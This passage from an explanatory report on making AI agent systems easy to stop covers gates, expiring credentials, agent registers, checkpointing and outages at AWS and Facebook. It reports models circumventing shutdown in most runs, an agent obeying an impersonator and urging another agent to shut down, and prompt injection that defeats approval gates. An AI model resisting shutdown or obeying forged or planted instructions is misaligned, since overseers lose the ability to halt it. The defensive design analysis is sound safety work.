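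A narrow stop often requires an extra judgment. Suppose the engineer could close the gate to the pricing agents alone, at a cost of $200 an hour, but would first have to decide that the ordering agents were healthy. Over five hours, she would save $4,000 compared with stopping all the agents. If she is wrong 16% of the time, the narrow stop is worthwhile only when a mistake costs less than $25,000. Ordering agents that waste $10,000 a minute would reach that amount in two and a half minutes, so she should stop all the agents unless the company has an automatic limit on purchases.

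## How stopping gets harder as automation spreads

The distributor's forty-step stop covers the systems the company runs today. If the company opens another cloud account, connects more services or lets its agents start helpers, the stop will need more steps, and the company may not notice until the next emergency. The number of steps grows for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

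### More parts and more copies

The simplest reason stopping gets harder is that the number of credentials is the number of accounts multiplied by the number of services. The distributor has three accounts and 12 services, so it has 36 credentials. If it added two accounts and eight services, it would have 100 credentials, and the whole stop would take 106 actions. With a 1% chance of error in each action, the chance of a successful stop would fall from 67% to 34%.

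Agents that do several things at once are also harder to pause. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five offer an approval gate, which is meant to pause an agent before a sensitive action until a person decides. In all five, the gate paused only its own branch of the work, so another action in the same step could go ahead while the person was still deciding. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models on unmodified frameworks. It is probably rarer in everyday use, because the models made their changes one at a time on more realistic customer-service tasks. But a malicious instruction hidden in an agent's input triggered the fault reliably.

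When agents start other agents, stopping the first one may leave its helpers running. Suppose a pricing agent and an ordering agent both give work to the same forecasting agent. *VERA* (2026), a proposed method for revoking agents' authority, keeps an agent active as long as anyone with valid authority still needs its work. The forecaster therefore stops only if an engineer revokes both agents' authority over it. Checking the effect of each revocation separately would miss this, so the method has to calculate their joint effect. This rule is sensible for routine changes, but in an emergency the engineer may prefer to stop everything the faulty agent started, including helpers that other agents share.

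### Redundancy and outside firms

Cloud software typically restarts crashed programs, retries failed requests and moves work to healthy machines. Unless configured otherwise, it treats a deliberate stop as another crash. If the engineer shuts down 60 pricing programs and a supervising program restarts them half a minute later, she has to turn off the supervisor first to keep them off, which adds a step and makes the order matter. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that redundancy can keep essential services going during a shutdown, but extra copies of the harmful process make it harder to interrupt.

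Resuming can also cause errors. One design Khan tested recovers from a pause by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning, so an agent that had placed an order just before the pause would place it again.

As more firms join the chain, the distributor has to ask others for stops it could once have made alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can reach them all. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and none can control the whole system alone. In the third, agents deal with each other on the open internet, where no central authority exists. Suppose each outside firm responds to an emergency request within an hour 90% of the time, independently of the others. A stop that needs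 three firms would get all three responses within the hour 73% of the time, and one that needs twelve would get all twelve only 28% of the time.

### From a local stop to a system-wide one

Adding links between agents can make a stop larger even if the number of agents stays the same. A link is any way one agent's output affects another, such as a forecast file that one writes and the other reads. The following model is illustrative and doesn't describe a real company.

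Suppose links form at random, with an average of c links per agent, and let S be the share of agents that belong to one large connected cluster. An agent is outside the cluster only if none of its links leads into it. In a large random network, the probability of that is e^(−cS), so:

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, and the agents form small, separate groups. Once c rises above 1, a large cluster appears and grows quickly.

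| Average links per agent (c) | Share in the large cluster (S) | Out of 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No large cluster | Small groups only |
| 1.1 | 18% | 70 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 233 |
| 3 | 94% | 376 |

In a system of 400 agents with c = 0.5, a bad forecast can reach an average of two agents, including the one where it started, so the engineer has to stop only those. Adding 200 links raises c to 1.5. The forecast then has a 58% chance of starting in a cluster of 233 agents, and if it does, the engineer has to stop all 233 to be certain that none of them acts on it.

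Adding agents doesn't always raise c, the average number of links per agent, but it does when any two agents have a fixed chance of sharing data. If that chance is 1 in 500, c is about 0.8 with 400 agents, and there is no large cluster. With 800 agents, c is about 1.6 and 64% of the agents belong to one large cluster, so a stop that would have been local now covers most of the company.

Real networks differ from this model in ways that can make a stop harder or easier. They have hubs, such as the distributor's rented model, and a fault in a hub can reach every agent even if the agents share no files. Many links run in only one direction, and most are between agents on the same team. Staff may also repair a fault while it is still spreading.

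Not every link passes on every fault. If each link passes on a fault only 30% of the time, a network with c = 3 behaves like one with c = 0.9, and the fault stays in a small group. A rule that makes ordering agents reject implausible forecasts can therefore limit a stop's reach without removing any links.

The model also covers only one network, whereas a company's agents depend on others, such as electricity and communications. Sienicki and Sienicki cite work by Buldyrev and colleagues, who found that linked networks can be more fragile together than each is alone, but caution that applying this result to real infrastructure requires evidence about its dependencies and protections. For the same reason, a company shouldn't treat c = 1 as a safety limit. The model is more useful as a warning that stops can suddenly become much larger, even after many earlier links seemed harmless.

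The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a related conclusion by studying industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he called a system tightly coupled if trouble in one part quickly affects the next and there is little slack to absorb it. He argued that if the parts also interact in ways that operators can't foresee, occasional serious accidents are a normal property of the system. Extra safety devices can contribute to these accidents by adding more interactions. Perez applies this thinking to agentic AI and wants the law to prepare for stops that fail.

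Perrow's theory has no agreed measure of coupling, so the distributor can't use it to work out how many links are too many. It does support adding slack, though. For example, if the ordering agents used yesterday's prices, staff would have a day to catch a wrong price before it led to unwanted stock.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lost its network address in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that updates the service's addresses. For reliability, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that applies the updates. One copy ran unusually late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the service with no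 address. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to do it by hand.

AWS engineers identified the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the database's address after 2 hours and 37 minutes. But many of AWS's own services depended on the database, so the disruption continued for nearly 12 more hours.

| What failed | Why | Recovered (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| Some database queries in every region | A defect made them use a sign-in service in Virginia | 1:20 a.m. |
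| Many sign-ins to the control console | The sign-in system depended on DynamoDB | 1:25 a.m. |
| Customers' support requests | A system holding account data wrongly blocked legitimate users | 2:40 a.m. |
| Starting new servers | AWS could not renew its leases on the physical machines | 1:50 p.m. |
| Some network connections | Faulty health checks took working equipment out of service | 2:09 p.m. |

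The leases are short-term claims that AWS's management software must keep renewing to be able to start anything on a machine. They expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted the management software in stages. Later that morning, they had to turn off an automatic failover, a safeguard that was removing healthy equipment.

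Self-expiring credentials would carry the same risk for the distributor, since 400 agents trying to renew at once could overload the renewal program.

During the outage, many customers also had trouble signing in to the control console for about an hour and a half, while servers that were already running stayed healthy. Agents on those servers could have kept working while their owner's engineers were unable to reach the console to stop them. An emergency login therefore has to work without the services that the agents run on.

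Companies that seem independent may also share a cloud. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that an AWS fault disabled the messaging service Signal for hours. If five of the distributor's 12 outside services run in the same AWS region, one fault there can disable all five.

This failure was accidental, so it doesn't show how long a deliberate stop would take. AWS later deliberately turned off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could fix the defect and add protections. It could do this only because the database could run without the automation.

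### The loss of alternatives

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Its staff may also have forgotten how to do the work by hand.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, but Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. According to Smalley's (2026) summary in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the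 chairmen warn that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

The years in that warning come from the comparison with earlier technology. For models that companies have adapted and built into other products, the committees estimate that replacement "can take months of work". IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports Airbnb's figure that Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that DoorDash, a delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately.

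Three companies can't represent the whole economy, and the chairmen are arguing for restrictions on these models. Still, DoorDash's estimates suggest that the number of models a company uses is a poor measure of its dependence, because one deeply embedded model can be harder to give up than all the others. DoorDash could presumably switch that model off quickly, but it might then spend half a year with a worse substitute or none. A company should therefore record how long each model takes to stop and how long it would take to replace.

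It also has to know which models it uses. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. If the government had ordered companies to stop using Moonshot's models, some of Cursor's customers might not have known the order affected them. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product.

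A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can't lose access to it overnight, as users of Fable 5 did when Anthropic had to withdraw it. But the developer also can't recall the model if it proves dangerous, so anyone trying to stop it has to find every copy.

### Is "just unplug it" a serious answer?

British foreign ministry officials once asked an AI researcher whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. *Can't we just unplug it?*, the researcher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six properties that make a system harder to unplug:

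- It gains power or influence faster than people can react.
- People don't notice its power or the harm it is doing.
- It has no single point of failure.
- People depend on it.
- It can defend itself, for example through cyberattacks or legal protection.
- It copies itself or expands.

The post argues that any one of these properties can be sufficient if it is strong enough. It deliberately does not address whether an AI system would have a motive to avoid being switched off.

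Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the claim that it is difficult to design a capable agent that would shut down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. A familiar argument for that claim is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them. The argument therefore needs further assumptions about which goals agents will have and how they will weigh them.

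Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence too narrow. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. None of these tasks involved significant harm, so Thorstad sees little basis for predicting how agents would behave in a catastrophe.

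Even if he is right about all of this, stopping could still be hard for the reasons in the forum post. The software behind the AWS outage had no motive to resist anyone, yet recovery took more than 14 hours. If all 400 of the distributor's agents accepted shutdown, its engineer would still have to revoke credentials and cancel orders.

But Thorstad's demand for evidence also applies to the post, which relies mainly on analogies and doesn't measure how much harder each property makes stopping. The evidence so far is mixed. Khan's tests and the AWS outage support the post's concern about robust, interconnected software, but DoorDash's estimate that it could replace most of its models almost at once suggests that wide use doesn't always create deep dependence. A company therefore needs to measure how hard its own systems are to stop rather than assume that stopping them is easy or impossible.

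### When centralised services make stopping simpler

Growth can also make stopping easier if it brings more activity under a single point of control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems as relatively straightforward when they are confined to data centres and much more difficult once they have spread to personal computers. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it didn't have to search for copies on its customers' machines.

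Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) argues that there is "no single plug to pull", because the strongest systems run across many computers. This makes cutting the power much harder, but a provider can still refuse requests on thousands of servers through one access system, so the number of machines matters less than whether a single control reaches them all.

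The distributor could simplify its stop by moving all its agents into one cloud account. It would then have 12 credentials to revoke, one set of programs to shut down and the prices to restore, which comes to 14 actions. If each action had a 1% chance of error, the stop would succeed 87% of the time instead of 67%. But an outage or a break-in at that account could then affect all 400 agents.

### A ceiling on complexity

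A company can limit this growth by measuring the complexity profile of its stop before and after each new deployment, and refusing any deployment that would take a count above a fixed ceiling. Comparing each profile only with the previous one is not enough, because fifteen deployments that each add two actions may all look harmless but together add thirty.

A company can use the error rate to set a ceiling on the number of actions. If each action fails with probability p, and the company wants all n actions to succeed with probability at least R, then n can be at most ln R / ln(1 − p).

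| Chance of error per action | Most actions for 90% success | Most actions for 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 22 |
| 4.3%, for a hurried engineer at night | 2 | 5 |

These limits are only as accurate as the error rates they are based on, but they show that the distributor's forty-step stop is far too long. Suppose the company builds the shared gate, sets a ceiling for each count, and then considers adding 50 agents that issue refunds. A contractor would run them in a fourth cloud account, with credentials for four services.

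| Count | Ceiling | Gate today | Refund agents outside the gate | Refund agents behind the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required actions | 10 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| People or firms | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Permissions | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Judgments | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ordering rules | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the new agents were outside the gate, they would meet every limit except the one on judgments, because the engineer would also have to decide whether the fault affected refunds. If she gets each judgment wrong 16% of the time, the chance of a successful stop falls from about 82% to 65%. The extra judgment causes most of that drop, and the five extra actions cause the rest.

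A ceiling can delay or block useful work. Similarly, Thorstad points out that training agents to accept shutdown can make them perform worse. The distributor can still keep the refund agents by putting them behind the gate. If the contractor won't allow that, the distributor can make it a written rule that refunds stop whenever the gate closes, which removes the second judgment and brings the deployment within the ceiling.

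## Building a stop that takes few actions

A shared gate can cut the distributor's stop from forty actions to three, but only if every agent must go through it, it closes on command, and the engineer can still reach it when other systems are down. A stop that needs no command would be even simpler, and expiring permissions come close to that.

### Permissions that expire

Suppose each agent has a credential that expires after five minutes unless a program renews it. To stop an agent, an engineer turns off renewal for its credential. No message has to reach the agent, so this also works on a forgotten copy running on an unlisted server.

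How long a credential lasts limits how much harm an agent can do after someone decides to stop it. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software access to accounts, a credential can last an hour. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a limit of well under a minute, based on a signed message, or heartbeat, that a parent agent sends every ten seconds. The table applies these limits to ordering agents that place 20 bad orders a minute at $500 each.

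| Type of permission | Longest access after renewals end | Bad orders in that time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour credential | 60 minutes | 1,200 | $600,000 |
| Five-minute credential | 5 minutes | 100 | $50,000 |
| Ten-second heartbeat | 40 seconds | About 13 | About $6,700 |

An agent has to attach a recent heartbeat to every request, and the receiving service rejects any request whose heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. Because the service counts age in ten-second steps, the last heartbeat can remain usable for up to 40 seconds after heartbeats stop. The service needs only its own clock and a stored key to check a heartbeat, so the stop works even if the network between the service and the company has failed.

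Deochake tested this on small groups of agents by shutting down the agent in charge. With one-hour credentials, five workers made 175 more tool calls in the next 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In another trial, a worker instructed to ignore all authentication errors kept trying, and all ten of its calls failed. These were sandbox tests of the inventor's own design, but the receiving service enforces the limit regardless of how the agents behave. A service whose clock runs slow will accept old heartbeats for longer, and the limit fails if someone steals the parent's signing key and keeps producing heartbeats.

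The main drawback of short-lived credentials is that if the renewal service fails, every agent stops. If credentials last L minutes and agents renew them every r minutes, each agent has between L − r and L minutes of access left when renewals fail. If L is five and r is one, an outage of less than four minutes stops no agents, and one of five minutes stops all 400. If the agents waited until 30 seconds before expiry to renew, an outage of just over 30 seconds would stop some of them. Early renewal therefore prevents many false stops without slowing a real stop.

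A longer lifetime also reduces false stops, but it slows real ones. In Deochake's simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost, services wrongly rejected 1.11% of requests when they accepted heartbeats up to 10 seconds old, and 0.15% when the limit was 30 seconds. After an outage, each agent should also wait a random time before renewing, to avoid a rush of renewals like the one that delayed AWS's recovery.

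Renewal must be conditional, because a program that renews every credential forever protects the distributor against little besides the program's own crashes. Perez notes that the value of a similar proposal for AI chips depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence. In a design published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, credentials last five minutes by default and renewals are limited, so a forgotten agent eventually loses access. The distributor could also make renewal depend on simple checks, such as whether the day's purchases are still within budget.

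Expiry doesn't stop orders that another program has already accepted. If the purchasing software has its own permanent credential, it will still send its queue of 200 orders after every agent has lost access. The check therefore has to happen just before an order leaves the company.

### One gate for every action

The gate is a program at that last point. An agent sends it a request to change a price or place an order, and the gate compares the request with a list of switches. If no switch applies, the gate adds the real credential and forwards the request. The agents never hold credentials for the 12 outside services, so they can't use those services while the gate is closed.

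Each request has labels for its agent, task and outside service, so the engineer can block any of these or the whole firm with one switch. Axios describes a commercial product that already works this way, the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. The Cloud Security Alliance's design can also revoke a chain of delegation, meaning an agent and everything it started.

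The case for a separate gate is that the stop controls built into agent software are unreliable. Besides the faulty approval gates, Khan found that in all six frameworks tested, an action could still take effect after the software reported the run as cancelled. Khan then built an external gate that blocked every kind of violation found in the tests. It added about a millisecond to each action and could approve about 12,000 actions a second, or 30 for each of the distributor's 400 agents, which is far more than they need.

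Khan's result holds only if every action goes through the gate. An agent that finds an old supplier password in a file can use it to bypass the gate. The distributor should therefore configure its servers so that the agents' programs can connect only to the gate and the rented model. Even then, agents on the same machine may affect one another through shared files.

A company that runs several copies of its gate has to close all of them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when some copies don't receive the order. They set up eight gateways and two relay servers, with each relay passing revocations on to four of the gateways, and then cut the link between one relay and its gateways. That relay still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked to the sender as if the revocation had worked. Of the 225 calls in the test, 112 reached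 the four gateways behind the broken link, and those gateways let all 112 through.

That share reflects the set-up, which put half the calls behind the broken link, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail. Across 20 runs in which a live AI agent chose its own actions, the same fault led the gateways to allow 344 calls after the revocation, and those calls made 145 changes to files and databases. When the revocation reached every gateway, they denied all 31 later calls. The engineer's screen should therefore show the gate as closed only when every copy has confirmed that it is closed and has rejected a harmless test request.

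The gate can also break, as Google's request-checking program, Service Control, did in the June 2025 outage. According to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis June 12 2025*, Service Control handles authorization, policies and quotas for every request. In its report, which Ventrata reproduces, Google promises to rebuild the program so that it "fails open", meaning requests go through when a check itself fails.

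Failing open is sensible for a quota check, since a customer who briefly exceeds a quota does little damage. A gate meant to stop agents should not fail open, because anything that crashed the gate would release them. The distributor's gate should fail closed for purchases, price changes and deliveries. It could fail open for requests that only read stock levels, so staff and agents can still see what is in the warehouse.

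Google had carefully released the code region by region before it failed. But according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the faulty part had no error handling and didn't run until the bad policy change arrived. The distributor should keep its stop switches in a small program separate from the business rules that staff edit every week, so that a badly written discount rule can't disable them.

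### A register of agents

A gate can block a specific agent only if it can identify that agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a register of agents include each agent's unique identifier, owner, operator and permitted tools, whether it may create other agents, and which of its actions need human approval. The paper also recommends a fresh approval whenever an agent's tools change. An agent that staff approved to read a calendar becomes much more dangerous if it later gains access to payments, even if its code stays the same.

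Registers go out of date quickly if they depend on people filling in forms. The gate can solve much of this problem by rejecting requests from unregistered agents. If an engineer forgets to register a new agent, the agent can't do anything outside its own server, and its owner will soon ask why.

An agent that starts other agents should give them credentials derived from its own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which revoking a parent's credential invalidates those of all the agents below it, so the engineer performs one action however many there are. Deochake tried this with 49 agents on four levels. After the top agent stopped, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds.

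A shared helper, like the forecasting agent that serves both pricing and ordering, is harder to deal with. If it stays on for ordering, it might still finish work for the pricing agent the engineer has just stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) suggests that the helper continue only if it explicitly switches to the authority of its remaining owner, and that every outside service refuse work under the old authority.

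They also examine the usual signs that an agent has stopped, none of which is sufficient.

| What the engineer sees | What it proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service accepted a cancellation | The request to cancel arrived | Helpers and queued jobs continue |
| The agent's program has ended | One program is no longer running | Remote tasks and scheduled jobs continue |
| The credential no longer works | Nobody can use that credential again | Derived credentials still work, and accepted orders go through |

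Zhu and Wang's protocol reports one of three results, in effect stopped, not stopped or unknown. A service that doesn't reply counts as unknown, however long the engineer waits. In their small test suite, runs that only cancelled a task or only retired its authority still let a scheduled action happen later. Runs that also blocked the old authority at the receiving end prevented the action. The tests used no real outside services. A supplier with no way to check old authority would remain "unknown" indefinitely, so the distributor would have to telephone them.

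Ending an agent's session also leaves its identity in place. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems after its access is revoked, and that an attacker could revive them. During an emergency, the engineer should suspend the identity, because she can reverse that if the alarm proves false. If an attacker had taken over the agent, staff should delete the identity afterwards and remove it from every access list.

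### Keeping the stop path separate

On October 4, 2021, Facebook's engineers lost access to the systems they needed to repair. According to Facebook (2021), a routine maintenance command was supposed to assess the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres, but it disconnected them all. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it.

An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names like facebook.com into numerical addresses, withdrew from the internet whenever they lost contact with the data centres. This works well when one site has a fault, because traffic goes to the others. But every site lost contact at once, so they all withdrew, and nobody could find Facebook's services even though the DNS servers were still running. The distributor's expiring permissions could fail the same way if a single network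 fault stopped every agent from renewing them.

The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools engineers used to investigate outages. Their normal network access was down, and so was the "out-of-band" access, a separate connection meant for emergencies. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them further. Employees also couldn't log on to the tools they used to communicate, according to news reports cited by Communications of the ACM. The outage began shortly before noon on the US east coast and lasted until the evening.

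Facebook concluded that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable when the systems are already down. But if the distributor's system is still buying unwanted stock, every minute the engineer can't reach it costs $10,000, so the company needs secure, quick access.

A second connection isn't enough, as Facebook found. The distributor should list everything the engineer uses between receiving an alert and confirming the stop, including her phone, the company login, the password manager, the chat system and the cloud console. It can then identify which of these would still work if all three cloud accounts and the office network failed together. A reasonable minimum is a laptop with a mobile connection, an emergency account that doesn't use the company login, and a list of IP addresses in case DNS is down.

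The agents must also be unable to change the path. An agent that helps maintain the company's servers might have permission to edit the gate's settings, and could then reopen the gate while trying to fix an apparent fault. Some suppliers build this separation into hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes NVIDIA Sentry, a design that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. NVIDIA states that Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its permitted area. A distributor that rents its servers may not be able to install such equipment, but it can put the gate in a separate account where no agent has any permissions.

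A separate path gives attackers another way in, and because staff rarely use it, an expired password or a flat battery can go unnoticed.

### Checking who gave the order

A stop that takes few actions is also easy to misuse. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that shut itself down for a researcher who was using its owner's display name. He first tried the name in a Discord channel where he and the agent had already spoken. The agent noticed that his permanent user ID wasn't the owner's and refused. He then opened a private channel with the agent, where it had no record of the earlier exchange. There it relied on the display name and the tone of his messages, and obeyed.

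Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the agent had some resistance, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user number in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without one.

False orders can also come from other agents. In another trial, a researcher persuaded the same agent to follow a shared "constitution" that the researcher could edit, then added a holiday on which the agent should make other agents shut down. The agent emailed one of them to try to get it to shut down.

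Perez argues that the system has to verify who sent a stop order and whether that person has the right to give it, and that neither check should depend on the agent. At the distributor, the engineer would sign her order with a hardware key, a small device that proves who she is, and send it to the gate. The order would specify what to stop and carry a serial number, and the gate would ignore any order whose number it had already passed. Without the serial number check, an attacker who had recorded last month's genuine order to resume work could send it again during an emergency.

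An order to resume should require stronger proof of authority than an order to stop, because a forged stop interrupts work but a forged resume restarts faulty agents. The company can also accept weaker proof for pausing one agent than for stopping all of them. Strict checks can lock out the right person, such as an engineer who left her key at the office, so the company needs a second person in another place who holds a second key.

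### Can a reliable system also be easy to stop?

Engineers routinely duplicate any single point of failure, a part whose loss would bring down the whole system, and each copy makes the system harder to stop. *Can't we just unplug it?* finds it unclear how to mitigate this. A reviewer of the distributor's gate would probably ask for a second gate, and its effect on the stop would depend on how the company connected it.

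Suppose each copy of the gate is out of order 0.1% of the time and blocks everything while it is out of order. Suppose also that each copy fails to close in 1% of stops. If the copies fail independently, the possible arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Work blocked by gate faults in a year | Stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 8.8 hours | 1 time in 100 |
| Two gates, and either can approve an action | 32 seconds | 1 in 50 |
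| Two gates, and both must approve | 17.5 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three gates, and any two must approve | 1.6 minutes | 1 in 3,400 |

The usual way to add a second gate is to let either one approve an action. This nearly eliminates outages but doubles the chance that a stop fails. Requiring both to approve nearly eliminates failed stops but doubles the chance of an outage. Having three gates vote gives most of both benefits, as it does in a chemical plant. But these figures are too optimistic, because three identical gates could all fail at once, as Google's checking programs did. The company should at least update them on different days.

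Voting on every action also makes each request wait for two answers, and some program must count the votes before contacting the supplier. That program is itself a single point of failure.

Voting on permission is easier. The distributor can run any number of copies of its gate, each able to approve actions alone, but only while it holds a permit that expires after five minutes. Three small programs issue the permits, and each permit needs signatures from two of them. If one issuer breaks down, the other two keep the company running. To halt everything, the engineer tells the issuers to stop signing, which works even if one of them doesn't receive the message.

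This arrangement would have limited the fault that Liu and colleagues created. The gateways behind the broken link would still not have received the order, but they would have closed within five minutes, when their permits ran out. The number of copies then hardly affects how hard the system is to stop, because the engineer doesn't have to find them.

The machines stay on, so logs remain intact, agents keep their memory of unfinished work, and staff can restart them without rebuilding anything. But the agents also keep calling the rented model, which adds charges, and a faulty agent may keep looking for a way around the gate. The engineer should therefore still shut down their programs, but she can wait until the gate has closed and save their state first.

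Some of the conflict remains, because a fault that disables two issuers for more than five minutes stops the whole firm, however many spare servers it has. The firm can accept this for ordering and pricing, which can wait, but it needs people who can take over chilled deliveries within the hour.

### The distributor before and after

The distributor could combine these choices by putting a copy of the gate in each cloud account and running the three permit issuers elsewhere, on equipment from different suppliers.

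| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for outside services | 36, valid until someone revokes them | 12, which only the gate holds |
| List of agents | Incomplete | The gate rejects any agent that isn't on it |
| Way to stop all agents | Separate work in three accounts | One signed order to the gate, then one shutdown command |
| Engineer's access | Company login, for two of the three accounts | Emergency login over a mobile network |
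| If a stop order doesn't arrive | Agents keep working | The gate closes within five minutes of the last permit |
| If the stop equipment fails | Agents keep working | Agents lose access, and staff handle urgent deliveries |

On the night of the wrong prices, the alert would still have woken the engineer at 2:00. If she had taken five minutes to decide that the fault was real, she would have closed the gate at 2:05. Closing the gate, shutting down the agents and restoring the prices takes 18 minutes, so the shop would have shown the right prices by 2:23, with a stop latency of 43 minutes instead of 90. If she couldn't have reached the gate, she could have told two of the issuers to stop signing, and the agents would have lost access by about 2:10.

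Nearly half of those 43 minutes would have passed before the alert. A rule in the gate that rejects any price cut above 30% would have blocked the first wrong price at 1:40, while everyone was asleep. A series of smaller cuts could still get past it, so the company also needs its trigger for price drift.

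## Keeping the cost of a stop low

Pausing the distributor's ordering agents for a half-hour check costs $5,000 if the alarm is false. That cost has four parts, and each needs a different remedy (the split is invented).

| Part of the cost | What causes it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost work | Agents repeat whatever they had not saved | $200 |
| Half-finished actions | Staff find out which orders went through and deal with duplicates | $2,000 |
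| Lost service | Stock arrives late | $1,800 |
| Restart | Staff check the agents and bring them back | $1,000 |

Only the lost service depends much on how long the pause lasts. The company pays the other $3,200 even if the engineer resumes the agents after one minute, which makes short, precautionary pauses expensive. If the company could cut the total cost of a pause to $1,000, pausing on the alert would be worthwhile with up to 350 false stops for each real fault, instead of 70.

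### Saving work before a stop

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state from which the program can resume. Engineers have studied checkpoints most closely for large computing jobs such as training a model, where thousands of chips work in step and one failure can interrupt them all. Saving more often reduces the work lost in each interruption but increases the time spent saving.

Let δ be the time a save takes, M the mean time between interruptions and T the time between saves. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the time. An interruption comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work, and repeating that work takes up a share T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two shares are equal:

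T = √(2δM)

Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, derive the Young–Daly formula, which gives the best interval between saves. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 186 minutes. At that rate, if a save took one minute, the best interval would be about 19 minutes, and a sudden stop would destroy about 10 minutes of work on average. Saves would take up about 5% of the time, and repeating lost work would take up about another 5%.

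Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a more recent Korean training run, on 504 chips in late 2025. Interruptions came every 56 hours on average and a save took about 18 seconds, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. For most of the run, the operators saved only every 133 minutes. They lost 2.2% of their time instead of 1.3%, so an interval three times too long added little to the loss.

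The timing of the stop mattered more. Runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 59 minutes of work, but those that operators stopped just after a save lost only three to six minutes. A planned pause limits the loss in the same way by saving first, although loading everything back took another 33 minutes on average.

The formula leaves out that loading time, which becomes the main source of lost time in the largest runs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that 100,000 chips would suffer a failure every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to restart, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Saving more often doesn't shorten the restart. The team instead divided the chips into groups that restart separately while the others keep working, which raised the share of time spent training to 80%. *SPARe* (2026) gives a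 different formula for runs where restarting dominates. If each save takes one minute, it puts the best interval between saves for the 100,000-chip example at about 8.5 minutes, compared with 6 under Young–Daly.

An agent is much easier to save than a training run, since its state is mostly text. It should save just before and just after each action that affects the outside world, however rarely anyone interrupts it. If a save takes half a second and interruptions come every ten days, Young–Daly gives an interval of 15 minutes, which is too long for the ordering agents. An agent that resumed from a 15-minute-old checkpoint would have no record of the orders placed since, and might place them all again.

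Saving first can also be dangerous if the agents keep working during the save. If they are buying unwanted stock, a one-minute save costs $10,000. This is another reason to close the gate before saving. The engineer should also limit the save to a minute and keep some older checkpoints, because the newest may already contain the fault.

### Actions caught halfway

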